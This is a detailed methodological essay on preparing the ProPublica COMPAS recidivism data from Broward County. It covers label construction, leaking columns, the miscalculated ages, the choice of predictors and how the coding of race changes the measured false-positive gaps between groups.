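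Among people without a new arrest, the share with two free years stays between 88% and 92% for screenings before mid-January 2014, then falls to 71% by 1 April. Barenstein therefore considers early January 2014 the cleanest cutoff that still keeps most of the data. The choice barely changes the base rate, which is 36.3% with a 15 January cutoff and 36.2% with a 1 April cutoff. He used 1 April to stay close to ProPublica's file.

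Neither cutoff restores the people ProPublica dropped because they spent too long in custody. These people make up roughly one in ten of those without a new arrest, even among people screened in 2013. Restoring them would lower the base rate to about 34%, the same figure Barenstein estimated from the full data using a method that allows for incomplete follow-up. A researcher who needs an accurate base rate should start from the full file and the database, and apply one date cutoff to everyone.

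The screening date should not be a predictor, whatever the cutoff. In the uncorrected file, a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone screened after 1 April 2014, and for nobody else, is right about 4,961 of 7,214 people (68.8%). It is more accurate than COMPAS and makes no false positives, yet it uses no information about the defendants except their screening date. Arrest and jail dates close to the screening carry almost the same information, and other columns leak the outcome in different ways.

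### The violent-recidivism label

The released violent-recidivism file has the same uneven follow-up and also omits people with a non-violent new arrest. A model trained on it therefore estimates the chance of a violent arrest among people who will not have a non-violent arrest instead, and nobody can identify those people at the time of screening.

The omission probably also makes prediction look easier. People with non-violent arrests are likely to resemble those with violent arrests in age and criminal record, so a model would often confuse the two groups. Without the non-violent group, the model mainly has to separate people with a violent arrest from people with no arrest.

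A researcher can repair the violent recidivism label by starting from the corrected two-year data and marking everyone with a violent arrest within two years as positive and everyone else as negative. The date of the violent offence is worth checking, because the flag for any recidivism includes arrests after two years and the violent flag may too. Few cases will be positive, so comparisons between racial groups will be less certain than for recidivism in general.

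### Arrests and offences

The outcome label records arrests rather than crimes, and changing the rows of the dataset cannot fix that. Some people offend without being caught, and police arrest some people who did nothing. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that this error differs by race, because policing differs between places and officers may be biased. According to Bao and colleagues, a 2021 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest rates for violent crimes also vary with features of the offence, including race, although researchers sometimes treat violent arrests as a safer measure.

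The corrected base rates are 42.8% for Black defendants and 30.2% for white defendants. If both groups actually re-offended equally often, and every arrest were of a real offender, Black re-offenders would have to be about 1.4 times as likely as white re-offenders to be arrested to produce this gap. A smaller ratio would explain only part of it. The Broward data cannot show what the true ratio is.

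When re-arrest is used as the label for re-offending, someone who re-offended without being arrested counts as a false positive if the model predicted re-arrest, even though they did re-offend. If such cases are more common in one group, that group's measured false positive rate will be too high relative to other groups' rates. A method that equalises the measured rates may then leave the true rates unequal. Bao and colleagues cite work showing that enforcing fairness on labels with this kind of error can reduce both accuracy and fairness, measured against the true outcomes.

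Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a less accurate prediction of arrests may be a better prediction of crime. They would exclude some categories of arrest, such as drug arrests, because the racial disparities are so large. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that every loss of measured accuracy harms public safety. It does not establish that a fairness constraint corrects the error in arrest data by the right amount, and they acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist.

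Coston is more cautious, using two-year re-arrest to illustrate a statistical test but stating that this does not endorse building predictive models on it. Researchers can also recalculate their results under different assumptions about how often offences lead to arrest in each group. If a conclusion changes under a plausible assumption, the label cannot support it. Self-reported offending, which researchers in other fields have used, would provide another check, but the Broward files do not include it.

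### People whose outcome nobody could observe

Records can show what people did after a judge released them, but not what detained people would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail, where earlier decisions hide the outcomes that a risk tool is supposed to predict.

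Training a model only on the observed cases can make it badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only people with one value of a feature. The new data then contain only those people, who all have the same outcome. Each retraining pushes the model further in the same direction, because the outcomes of rejected people, which could correct it, are never observed.

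The Broward data have a milder form of the problem because many defendants spent time in jail and then went free, so their later arrests appear in the data. The missing people are mainly the roughly one in ten, described above, who were held too long to have two free years. If judges detained people partly for reasons related to race, the missing people will differ between racial groups. This is difficult to correct because, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes, the data do not clearly indicate who was detained before trial.

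Coston names the absence of detained people as a limit on the COMPAS analysis, since courts would apply the tool to everyone. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which presents software for outcomes recorded with error, uses a different pretrial tool and can also evaluate its predictions only on released people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tries to overcome this limit with a simulation built from the COMPAS data. An algorithm chooses jail or bail for each simulated person based on age and number of prior offences, and a person who re-offends on bail gains one more prior offence. The new method was the only one to reduce the gap in accuracy between Black and white people below 0.05. The simulation is a useful test of the method because researchers can know the outcome even for people the algorithm jails, but they cannot use it to learn what the real detainees in Broward County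 would have done.

### Two years and the pretrial period

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, but the two-year label also counts arrests made after a case has closed. Someone whose case ended after four months counts as a recidivist if they were arrested again in month 20. Bao and colleagues list this as a bias in the outcome, because such an arrest does not show whether release before trial was safe.

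The label also leaves out flight risk, one of the main things a bail judge must consider. Records of missed court dates would only partly measure this risk, since people also miss court because of work, transport or scheduling problems. Two-year recidivism matches what Northpointe said its recidivism score was meant to predict. Researchers can use it to compare methods for predicting re-arrest over two years, but they would need a different outcome to judge whom a court should release before trial.

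## Choosing the predictors: criminal history, charge and age

Only about ten of the 53 columns in the two-year file describe what the authorities could have known about a defendant at the screening. The rest identify the person, repeat another column, give COMPAS results or record later events. Le Quy and colleagues classify 31 of the attributes as categorical, so a researcher who lets software encode every column will turn names and case numbers into predictors.

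### The columns by kind

| Kind | Columns | Suitable as predictors? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult record | priors_count | yes |
| Juvenile record | juv_fel_count, juv_misd_count, juv_other_count | yes |
| Current charge | c_charge_degree, c_charge_desc | yes, but the description needs grouping |
| Age | age, age_cat, dob | yes, after recalculation |
| Sex and race | sex, race | depends on the fairness question |
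| COMPAS results | decile_score, score_text, v_decile_score, v_score_text | only in a study of COMPAS |
| Dates of the original case | c_offense_date, c_arrest_date, days_b_screening_arrest and similar | no; they serve to filter rows |
| Custody | c_jail_in, c_jail_out, in_custody, out_custody | no |
| Later offences | everything beginning r_ or vr_ | no |
| Recidivism flags | is_recid, is_violent_recid, violent_recid, event | no |
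| Follow-up | start, end | no |
| Identity and administration | id, names, case number, screening dates, assessment type | no |

The main measure of criminal history is priors_count, the number of adult priors. Researchers variously describe it as a count of offences, arrests or convictions. The documentation does not settle which is correct. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that ProPublica released its raw data and analysis code, but not the code that turned the raw records into counts. Arrest and charge counts can differ widely. When Rudin and her co-authors rebuilt the histories from the raw records, one person had 22 prior arrests and 40 prior charges.

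*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* converts the main variables to yes or no and counts new arrests for each value. Its labels for criminal history appear to be reversed, since they would make people with a clean record more likely to have a new arrest. The table below swaps them. It counts a new arrest at any time before the records end. The rates are too high because they include the 998 extra people described earlier.

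| Group | Share of the 7,214 people | Share of group with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Adult record | 70% | 55% |
| No adult record | 30% | 31% |
| Juvenile record | 13% | 74% |
| No juvenile record | 87% | 44% |
| Misdemeanour charge | 35% | 41% |
| More serious charge | 65% | 52% |
| Men | 81% | 51% |
| Women | 19% | 38% |
| Recorded age 18 to 20 | 3% | 79% |
| Recorded age over 20 | 97% | 47% |

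A juvenile record predicts recidivism more strongly than an adult record does, but it improves overall accuracy less because few people have a juvenile record. The degree of the current charge only weakly distinguishes people who reoffend from those who do not.

### Columns that leak the outcome

The columns beginning with r_ give the new offence's case number, charge, dates and jail stay. Those beginning with vr_ do the same for a new violent offence. They are empty for people with no such offence, so even a variable based only on whether a cell is empty reveals the outcome. A model that copied the is_recid flag would match the two-year label 97% of the time.

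The start, end and event columns come from ProPublica's survival analysis. The end column gives the day a period of freedom ended, and event marks whether a new offence ended it, so together they nearly duplicate the label.

The problem with custody dates is less obvious. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* reports that 69% of the people in ProPublica's data took the COMPAS survey on the day they entered jail or the day after. For many of them, the release date in c_jail_out was still in the future, and it depended partly on a bail decision that a judge made with the score at hand. The in_custody and out_custody columns can refer to a stay that began months after the screening. A "length of stay" variable built from any of these dates gives the model information that nobody had when the county scored the defendant.

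Screening dates also leak information about the outcome, because follow-up was uneven. COMPAS scores predate the outcome and so do not leak it, but a model that uses them partly reproduces COMPAS and is no longer an independent alternative to it.

The file contains two columns named decile_score and two named priors_count, and the Python library pandas renames the second copies decile_score.1 and priors_count.1. Including a duplicate doesn't leak the outcome into the predictors, but a regression may split the effect of priors between the two copies, making each look unimportant.

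### Age in the wrong year

ProPublica calculated each person's age as of early April 2016, when it collected the data, rather than at the screening. Barenstein noticed this and put the error at up to two years, but it is larger for many people. The county carried out the screenings between January 2013 and December 2014, so the recorded ages are about 15 to 39 months too high.

Slightly overstating everyone's age would be fairly harmless by itself, but with the uneven follow-up it also inflates the recidivism rate at the youngest recorded ages. If a defendant with a recorded age of 19 was at least 18 when the county screened him, the screening took place less than two years before April 2016. ProPublica kept people screened that late only if they had a new arrest, so every such defendant in the file is a recidivist, whatever the real risk at that age. This probably accounts for much of the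 79% rate among people recorded as 18 to 20. It may also partly explain why the re-arrest model built by Tan, Caruana and colleagues assigned very high risk to the youngest defendants.

Dropping everyone screened after 1 April 2014 removes this artefact but leaves the ages wrong. The file includes dates of birth and screening dates, so a researcher can recalculate age at screening, round it down to whole years and rebuild the age bands. Rudin and colleagues used age at screening in their own data.

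### Encoding one defendant

In an invented example, a man born on 10 May 1990 is arrested for third-degree grand theft, a felony, and the county screens him on 15 March 2013. He has two adult priors and one juvenile misdemeanour.

| Predictor | Value in the file | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | 1 (female = 0) |
| Age | 25 | 22, after recalculation |
| Adult priors | 2 | 2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0 | 0 |
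| Juvenile misdemeanours | 1 | 1 |
| Other juvenile offences | 0 | 0 |
| Charge degree | F | 1 (misdemeanour = 0) |

The model receives the row 1, 22, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 22 is the defendant's age. A researcher who prefers age bands replaces the 22 with three yes-or-no columns, for under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. The defendant's values in these columns are 1, 0, 0. If the researcher had used the recorded age of 25, the values would have been 0, 1, 0, which would have put this 22-year-old in the same band as a 44-year-old.

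In a logistic regression, entering priors as a plain count means that each additional prior multiplies the odds of recidivism by the same factor, so going from none to one has the same effect as going from 20 to 21. Grouping the count into bands or taking its logarithm relaxes that assumption. Decision trees need neither because they learn cutoffs from the data.

The charge description column is hard to use because it holds hundreds of different phrases, and many rows contain "arrest case no charge" instead of an offence. Giving each phrase its own yes-or-no column produces hundreds of predictors, many of which apply to only a few people, and a flexible model can memorise those people's outcomes. Grouping the phrases into types such as violent, property, drug and driving offences avoids this but requires judgement, which a paper should document. Many researchers use only the charge degree.

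### Feature sets in common use

Many researchers never make these choices themselves because they load the data through a toolkit. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source collection of fairness methods, comes with two versions. The standard loader keeps ten predictors, which become about 400 columns because they include the charge description. A simplified version keeps five predictors and only Black and white defendants. It also sorts priors into three bands, which puts a person with four priors in the same band as one with thirty.

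Both versions include race and sex among the predictors unless the user removes them. Two papers that each report "logistic regression on AIF360's COMPAS data" may therefore differ in the number of columns, the people included and whether race was a predictor.

Other sets of predictors come from well-known studies. ProPublica used a short list in its regression. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with models that used either seven predictors or two.

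| Feature set | Age | Adult priors | Juvenile record | Current charge | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, standard | years and bands | count | three counts | degree and description | yes | yes |
| AIF360, simplified | bands | three bands | no | degree | yes | yes |
| ProPublica's regression | bands | count | no | degree | yes | yes |
| Dressel and Farid, seven | years | count | two counts | degree and charge | yes | no |
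| Dressel and Farid, two | years | count | no | no | no | no |
| *Shapley variable importance cloud* | over 20 or not | any or none | any or none | misdemeanour or not | yes | yes |

ProPublica's regression also included later re-arrest, which anyone reusing its variables in a predictive model has to leave out. The all-binary set is weak on age because its only age variable separates the 220 people recorded as 18 to 20 from everyone else, and the age artefact is concentrated among those 220.

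### What COMPAS had and the files lack

ProPublica's files contain few of the answers to the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on another risk tool, cites two of the questions: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

Even the smaller set of items used to calculate the recidivism score is mostly missing from the dataset. Based on the company's documentation, Rudin and colleagues trace the general score to two age variables and three subscales, which contain 26 items in total. After adding probation data from the county clerk, they could reconstruct all four items on criminal involvement, but they had none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse. The current charge, which most researchers include, is not an input to the score.

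### How much the predictors can tell

Despite these gaps, a simple model does as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid trained a logistic regression on their seven predictors, and it was right for 66.6% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. When they used only age and the number of priors, accuracy and racial differences in the errors stayed close to those of COMPAS. A summary of the study by the business school Chicago Booth puts the two-variable model slightly ahead.

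Later work has improved accuracy only a little. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on 1,000 of the Broward defendants. Its logistic regression on sex, age, current charge and adult and juvenile priors was 68% accurate, against 65% for COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues tried four methods with more detailed criminal histories. Without race as a predictor, accuracy was 67.0% for logistic regression, 67.9% for random forests, 68.8% for boosted trees and 69.4% for a support vector machine.

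The gain from 65% to 69% is smaller than it looks because the samples differ. Rudin and colleagues required two years of follow-up for everyone. Predicting no new arrest for anyone is right 64% of the time in the corrected two-year file, which approximately meets that requirement, but only 55% of the time in the uncorrected file. No method with legitimate predictors reached 70% for two-year recidivism in these studies, so a paper that reports 80% or 90% has probably predicted a different outcome or used a column that leaks the outcome.

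The missing questionnaire items might still be useful. Lin and colleagues tested this with data from two other states, where they could add ten risk factors, such as employment and substance use, to the basic five. Adding them barely changed classification accuracy, but it made the models better at ranking people by risk. Accuracy barely changed because few people in those data had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for almost everyone, with or without the extra information. An experiment on the Broward data that reports only accuracy could miss an improvement in the same way, so AUC is a useful second measure.

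Many methods estimate which predictor matters most by swapping values between people and measuring how the prediction changes. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that this can combine the youngest defendant's age with the longest record in the file, describing a person who could hardly exist. The model's prediction for such a case isn't based on similar examples. The paper's alternative compares only real defendants who resemble each other on the chosen variables.

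### ProPublica's regression, step by step

The "45 percent more likely" in ProPublica's story comes from a logistic regression of the COMPAS score on several of these variables. The model adds coefficients on the log-odds scale, starting from an intercept of −1.526. This is the log odds of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later arrest. His odds of such a score are e^−1.526, or 0.217, and the probability is 0.217/1.217, or 0.18.

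Being Black adds 0.477 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.61. The standard error of 0.069 gives a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 1.8. Each prior adds 0.269, so in this model being Black has about the same effect on the score as 1.8 priors.

An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If *p* is the probability for a white defendant and OR the odds ratio, the ratio of the two probabilities is

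OR / (1 − *p* + *p* × OR).

With *p* = 0.18 and OR = 1.61 this comes to 1.45, the published figure, which belongs to that one starting profile. The same coefficient gives quite different ratios for other people:

| Defendant | Probability if white | Probability if Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man over 45, misdemeanour, no priors, no new arrest | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.57 |
| Man aged 25 to 45, felony, no priors, no new arrest | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
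| Man under 25, felony, three priors, new arrest | 78.2% | 85.2% | 1.09 |

ProPublica uses the same baseline for its other comparisons, including its statement that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score. The odds ratio is harder to quote, but it does not depend on which baseline profile is chosen.

The age error also affects these predictions. If the hypothetical defendant above is white and has no later arrest, his predicted probability of a higher score is 27% in the age band for his recorded age and 58% in the correct band. The 58% is only a rough guide, because refitting the model with correct ages would also change the coefficients.

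### The objection from Rudin, Wang and Coker

Rudin and colleagues argue that the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression may result from how ProPublica modelled age. The regression uses three age bands and treats everyone within a band as the same age. In Broward County the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both ages fall in the middle band. If COMPAS gives a 27-year-old a higher score than a 33-year-old, the regression cannot attribute the difference to age and may attribute it to race.

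They plotted raw COMPAS scores, the unrounded values used to assign the deciles, against age at screening. They reasoned that at most ages somebody would have the lowest possible value on every other input, so the lower edge of the plot should show the contribution of age alone. About 100 people with no recorded criminal involvement defined that edge. It falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. On this estimate, the score falls by about a third of a point over the six years between the two medians, and by more than 0.8 across the whole middle age band.

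They then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race as a predictor. Adding race lowered the typical error only slightly, for example from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The criticism of the age bands is sound, but the conclusion about race is less secure. Average error can fall only slightly even when there is a noticeable difference between groups. If the improvement in the linear model came from a gap between Black defendants and everyone else, two groups of about equal size, that gap would have to be at least 0.2 points. By their own estimate of the age effect, being four years older would make the same difference to a young defendant's score. They also reran ProPublica's regression on 5,759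 of their own records and got a race coefficient of 0.521, slightly above the original. This shows that the result holds under a different preparation of the data, but because the rerun kept the three age bands, it does not test their objection.

A better regression would enter age at screening as a smooth curve and let the effect of priors level off. A remaining coefficient for race could still reflect answers missing from the dataset, on work, education and drug use, which may differ between groups, so it would not prove that COMPAS uses race.

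Rudin and colleagues extend the argument to the error rates ProPublica reported. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for African Americans, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white people. Age alone can thus produce the pattern ProPublica found, although the gaps are about half the size of those for COMPAS. Whether this makes the gaps acceptable depends on the ethical question of whether it is fair to count youth against a defendant.

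### Incomplete and inconsistent histories

The criminal histories also have gaps. Rudin and colleagues found people with no charge near their screening date and took this as a sign of missing charges, since something must have led to the screening. The probation records they used sometimes showed a person starting probation twice without leaving it in between. Offences outside Broward County may not appear at all. Missing priors would also explain why, as Barenstein mentions, some people have high scores but no recorded priors and a non-violent current offence.

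More strikingly, Rudin and colleagues also list people with long, serious records who had very low scores for violence. One had 22 prior arrests, with charges including robbery with a deadly weapon, and received the lowest possible score. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered wrong information into COMPAS or left information out. Another possible explanation is that ProPublica matched some low scores to strangers' records. The likely number of wrong matches is far larger than the number of people on the list.

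Random gaps in the priors count mostly weaken its apparent effect in a predictive model. Gaps that differ by race would be a more serious problem, because the same count would then reflect different criminal histories in different groups. Comparing the counts with statewide records would reveal such a difference, but the public files do not include those records.

### Prior arrests and policing

Arrest records, even complete ones, reflect policing as well as conduct. Suppose two people of the same age each commit ten offences, and police arrest one of them four times and the other twice because they patrol the first one's neighbourhood more heavily. Based on the estimate in ProPublica's regression, the first person's two extra priors multiply the odds of a medium or high COMPAS score by 1.7, even though both people behaved the same way. Criminal history can therefore act as a proxy for race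 whenever policing differs by race.

The usual tests of a model do not reveal the problem, because the outcome is also an arrest and so shares the predictor's distortion. If police keep patrolling the first neighbourhood more heavily, the first person is more likely to be arrested again, and the model gains accuracy by predicting it. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that much of the research on fair machine learning fails to account for problems of this kind in the underlying crime data.

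Researchers can test how much a result depends on the arrests most open to police discretion. ProPublica's database lists individual charges, so they can count felonies separately or leave out minor drug offences, then compare the models. Removing criminal history altogether is harder to defend. Rudin and colleagues doubt that any useful predictors of recidivism would remain without criminal history and age. They also note that criminal history does not depend on defendants answering truthfully, whereas the questionnaire includes self-reported items, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, that measure social disadvantage more directly than an arrest record does.

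## Deciding how to record race and the other protected attributes

Researchers using the Broward County data usually compare a model's errors across racial groups. The race column has six values, which most papers reduce to two. Depending on how they do this, the same scores and outcomes give a gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for the two groups of anywhere from 14 to 23 percentage points.

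### Where the race column comes from

ProPublica took each defendant's race from the Sheriff's Office's classification, which may differ from the defendant's own answer. People in Adult, the census-based dataset that fairness researchers use most, reported their own race. The Broward race column also allows only one value per person, so it cannot show that someone is both Black and Hispanic.

| Recorded race | Two-year file | Share of two-year file | New arrest within two years | Filtered file |
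|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ("African-American") | 3,696 | 51.2% | 1,901 | 3,175 |
| White ("Caucasian") | 2,454 | 34.0% | 966 | 2,103 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 8.8% | 232 | 509 |
| Other | 377 | 5.2% | 133 | 343 |
| Asian | 32 | 0.4% | 9 | 31 |
| Native American | 18 | 0.2% | 10 | 11 |

ProPublica's row filters remove about 14% of Black and white defendants, but 20% of Hispanic defendants and 7 of the 18 Native Americans. Nearly everyone removed failed the 30-day test, which can be a sign of a wrong match. Matching by name may go wrong more often for Hispanic people because many use two surnames, which clerks may enter inconsistently. That might explain the higher removal rate for Hispanic defendants, though the files alone are not enough to confirm it.

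### Hispanic as a race

The sheriff's column lists Hispanic as a race, although when the county made these records the US Census Bureau treated it as an ethnicity and asked about it separately. Bao and colleagues criticise this, and point out that the column has no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In 2024 the federal standard changed to a single question that includes Hispanic among the options, but respondents can choose more than one.

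A Hispanic defendant may appear in the file as Hispanic, white, Black or Other, depending on who filled in the form. About a quarter of Broward County's residents were Hispanic at the 2010 census, but 8.8% of the people in the two-year file are recorded as Hispanic. Differences in arrest rates could explain some of the gap, but it would also appear if officials often recorded Hispanic people as white.

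Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, used the filtered file to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, following the Census Bureau in treating Hispanic as an ethnicity. Hispanic defendants had lower scores and a re-arrest rate about 20% lower. The score also predicted re-arrest less well for them. Among people in the high band, 57% of Hispanic defendants had a new arrest, against 75% of the others. In a regression, each extra point on the decile scale raised the odds of re-arrest by less for Hispanic defendants. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) and persisted when she controlled for age, sex and prior offences.

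Northpointe's defence was that a score is fair if it means the same thing for every group, but on Hamilton's figures a high score means something different for Hispanic defendants. The size of the difference is uncertain because her percentages imply that fewer than 50 Hispanic defendants had a high score, which gives the 57% figure a 95% interval of about 43% to 70%.

Hamilton reports that COMPAS caught about 50% more of the non-Hispanic recidivists than of the Hispanic ones. Part of that difference is the familiar one between Black defendants and everybody else, because 56% of the 5,663 non-Hispanic defendants are Black, and COMPAS misses fewer re-arrests among Black defendants than among white ones.

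She thinks cultural differences quite likely explain the weaker predictions, but she did not measure any. Bad record matching is a rival explanation. If Hispanic defendants are more often matched to someone else's score or criminal record, COMPAS will look less accurate for them even if it is not. Confusion between the labels "white" and "Hispanic" is a less likely cause, because mixing two groups at random tends to make them look more alike.

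### How reliable the labels are

The best evidence on misrecorded race comes from San Francisco court records in which many people appear more than once. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, used these repeat appearances to check whether each person's race was always recorded the same way. For each racial category, they took everyone recorded under it at least once and averaged the share of each person's records that listed it.

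| Label received at least once | Records with the same label | Records labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 98.4% | 0.4% |
| White | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Hispanic | 48.4% | 35.7% |
| Other | 46.0% | 25.9% |

People recorded as Hispanic at least once had a different label in about half of their records, most often "white". Lum and colleagues concluded that only the Black label was consistent enough to use, and divided their data into Black and non-Black people.

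Consistent records can still be wrong, since officials could repeat a mistake or copy an old entry. San Francisco's practices may also differ from Broward County's. But the result suggests that most errors in Broward's race column are mix-ups among white, Hispanic and Other, which would leave the Black group almost unchanged.

Errors of that kind would not overturn ProPublica's finding. If a fifth of the defendants recorded as white with no new arrest were Hispanic, and their false positive rate was 18.8%, the rate among people whom the file records as neither Black nor white, then the rate for the remaining white defendants would be 24.6% instead of 23.5%. The gap with Black defendants would shrink by about one percentage point. The errors would affect an estimate for Hispanic defendants more, because the misrecorded people would make up a large part of that group.

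Some fairness methods for data with unreliable group labels can show that a correction reduces a disparity without establishing how large the disparity is. Bao and colleagues argue that such methods are less useful in criminal justice, where people need to know the size of the disparity, and suggest that the field may need its own studies of how often officials misreport race.

A deeper objection is that a person's race may have no single correct value to recover. *Racial categories in machine learning* argues that racial categories result from social processes and are not simple properties of a person. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) asks researchers to be open about which racial categories they use, how they measured them and why they chose them. The sheriff's label is relevant for detecting whether officials treat people differently according to the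 race they perceive. It is a worse guide to how people who identify as Hispanic fare.

### Four ways to code race

A researcher can keep all six groups, keep only Black and white defendants, compare Black defendants with everyone else, or compare white defendants with everyone else. The table shows how COMPAS performs for the groups these choices create. The figures come from adding and subtracting the counts ProPublica published for the two-year file. They count a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest.

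| Group | People | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 51.4% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| White | 2,454 | 39.4% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Neither Black nor white | 1,064 | 36.1% | 18.8% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| Everyone except Black defendants | 3,518 | 38.4% | 22.0% | 50.7% | 58.3% |
| Everyone except white defendants | 4,760 | 48.0% | 37.7% | 33.0% | 62.1% |

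The 1,064 people in the third row have error rates even further from those of Black defendants than white defendants do. Adding them to the white group widens the racial gap slightly, from 21.4 to 22.8 percentage points for false positives and from 19.7 to 22.7 for false negatives. Adding them to the Black group instead lowers that group's high false positive rate, since theirs is low, and narrows the gaps to 14.2 and 14.7 points.

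Comparing white defendants with everyone else reduces the measured gap in false positives by about a third. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because AIF360's standard COMPAS loader codes race this way by default. An author who uses that loader to test a new method, measures a gap of 14 points and compares it with ProPublica's 21 will see an improvement that the method did not produce.

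The effect also depends on the outcome. For the violence score, ProPublica's counts give a false positive rate of 18.5% for white defendants and 18.6% for all non-Black defendants, so the gap from the 38.1% rate for Black defendants is nearly the same with either comparison group.

How researchers code a protected attribute also determines which groups a fairness guarantee covers. In *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the COMPAS data and aimed for 25% of its predictions of re-arrest to be wrong. With one cutoff for everybody, the overall share was close to the target, but the shares for individual racial groups were not. Their own method, which leaves uncertain cases undecided, brought each group to about 25%. Among non-Black defendants with a medium or high COMPAS score, 41.7% had no new arrest, but the figure was 40.9% for white defendants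 and 44.3% for the others. A method that controlled only the combined figure could leave this difference in place.

### What published studies do

Simson and colleagues set out to learn how fairness researchers treat small groups. They annotated 280 experiments in 142 publications, where each experiment is one publication's use of one dataset, and took COMPAS as their detailed case. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct what the authors had done with race:

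| Treatment of race | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of the 59 publications, 53 kept only two groups. The most common choice was to keep Black and white defendants and drop everyone else. Only the one publication that used the full data kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

Simson and colleagues then applied each treatment to the two-year file and measured the resulting racial make-up. Dropping everyone except Black and white defendants removes 14.7% of the people and raises the Black share from 51% to 60%. Merging everyone who is not Black into one group makes the data 51% Black and 49% non-Black. Merging everyone who is not white makes it 66% non-white and 34% white. They did not test how these choices affect comparisons of models on COMPAS.

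They suspect authors prefer two groups partly because many fairness methods are easier to apply to two, and partly because benchmark comparisons are simpler. The main sample covers publications from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same habits. They object that researchers who study unfair treatment of minorities are themselves leaving minorities out, which makes it look normal to do the same in real systems.

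### Groups too small to estimate

The objection is persuasive for the 637 Hispanic defendants. It is harder to act on for the 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants, because groups this small give imprecise rearrest rates. In the two-year file, 10 of the 18 Native Americans (56%) had a new arrest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 75%. That interval includes the base rates of both Black and white defendants. ProPublica's filters leave 11 Native Americans, of whom 5 (45%) had a new arrest. Nine of the 32 Asian defendants had a new arrest, with an interval of about 16% to 45%.

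Error rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only part of the group. Only eight Native American defendants had no new arrest, so one person's score can change the false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. If four of the eight had a medium or high score, the rate would be 50%, with an uncertainty range of about 22% to 78%. A researcher who sets aside 30% of the file to test a model can expect two or three of those eight people in the test data.

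ProPublica kept all six groups in its regression of the COMPAS score, and the results show the same problem. The odds ratios below compare each group to white defendants with the same sex, age band, charge degree, number of priors and later re-arrest status.

| Group | Odds of a medium or high score, relative to white defendants | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.61 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
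| Other | 0.44 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| Native American | 4.03 | 0.9 to 18 |

The Native American estimate is the most extreme in the table, but it is compatible with no difference. The Hispanic and Other estimates are precise enough to show that these groups received lower scores than comparable white defendants. This is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable with the white group.

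Small groups are a particular problem when a study reports the largest gap between any two groups, a common way to extend equalized odds to more than two groups. If all six groups are included, the largest gap will often involve the Asian or Native American defendants and may change completely with a different random split. A method could appear fairest because of how it classified one or two people.

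### Sex and age

The file records sex with two values, and the filtered version has 4,997 men and 1,175 women, enough for separate estimates. ProPublica found that women were 19.4% more likely than men with similar records and outcomes to receive a medium or high recidivism score, but their odds of a higher violence score were about half those of comparable men. Researchers who claim that COMPAS is harsher on one sex therefore need to specify which score they mean.

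AIF360 labels women as the "privileged" group in its COMPAS data and men as the privileged group in its Adult data. Using the Adult setting for COMPAS will reverse the sign of every difference between the sexes.

Age is harder to treat as a protected attribute because, although many anti-discrimination laws cover it, it also strongly predicts re-arrest. ProPublica estimated that defendants under 25 were 6.4 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher COMPAS violence score.

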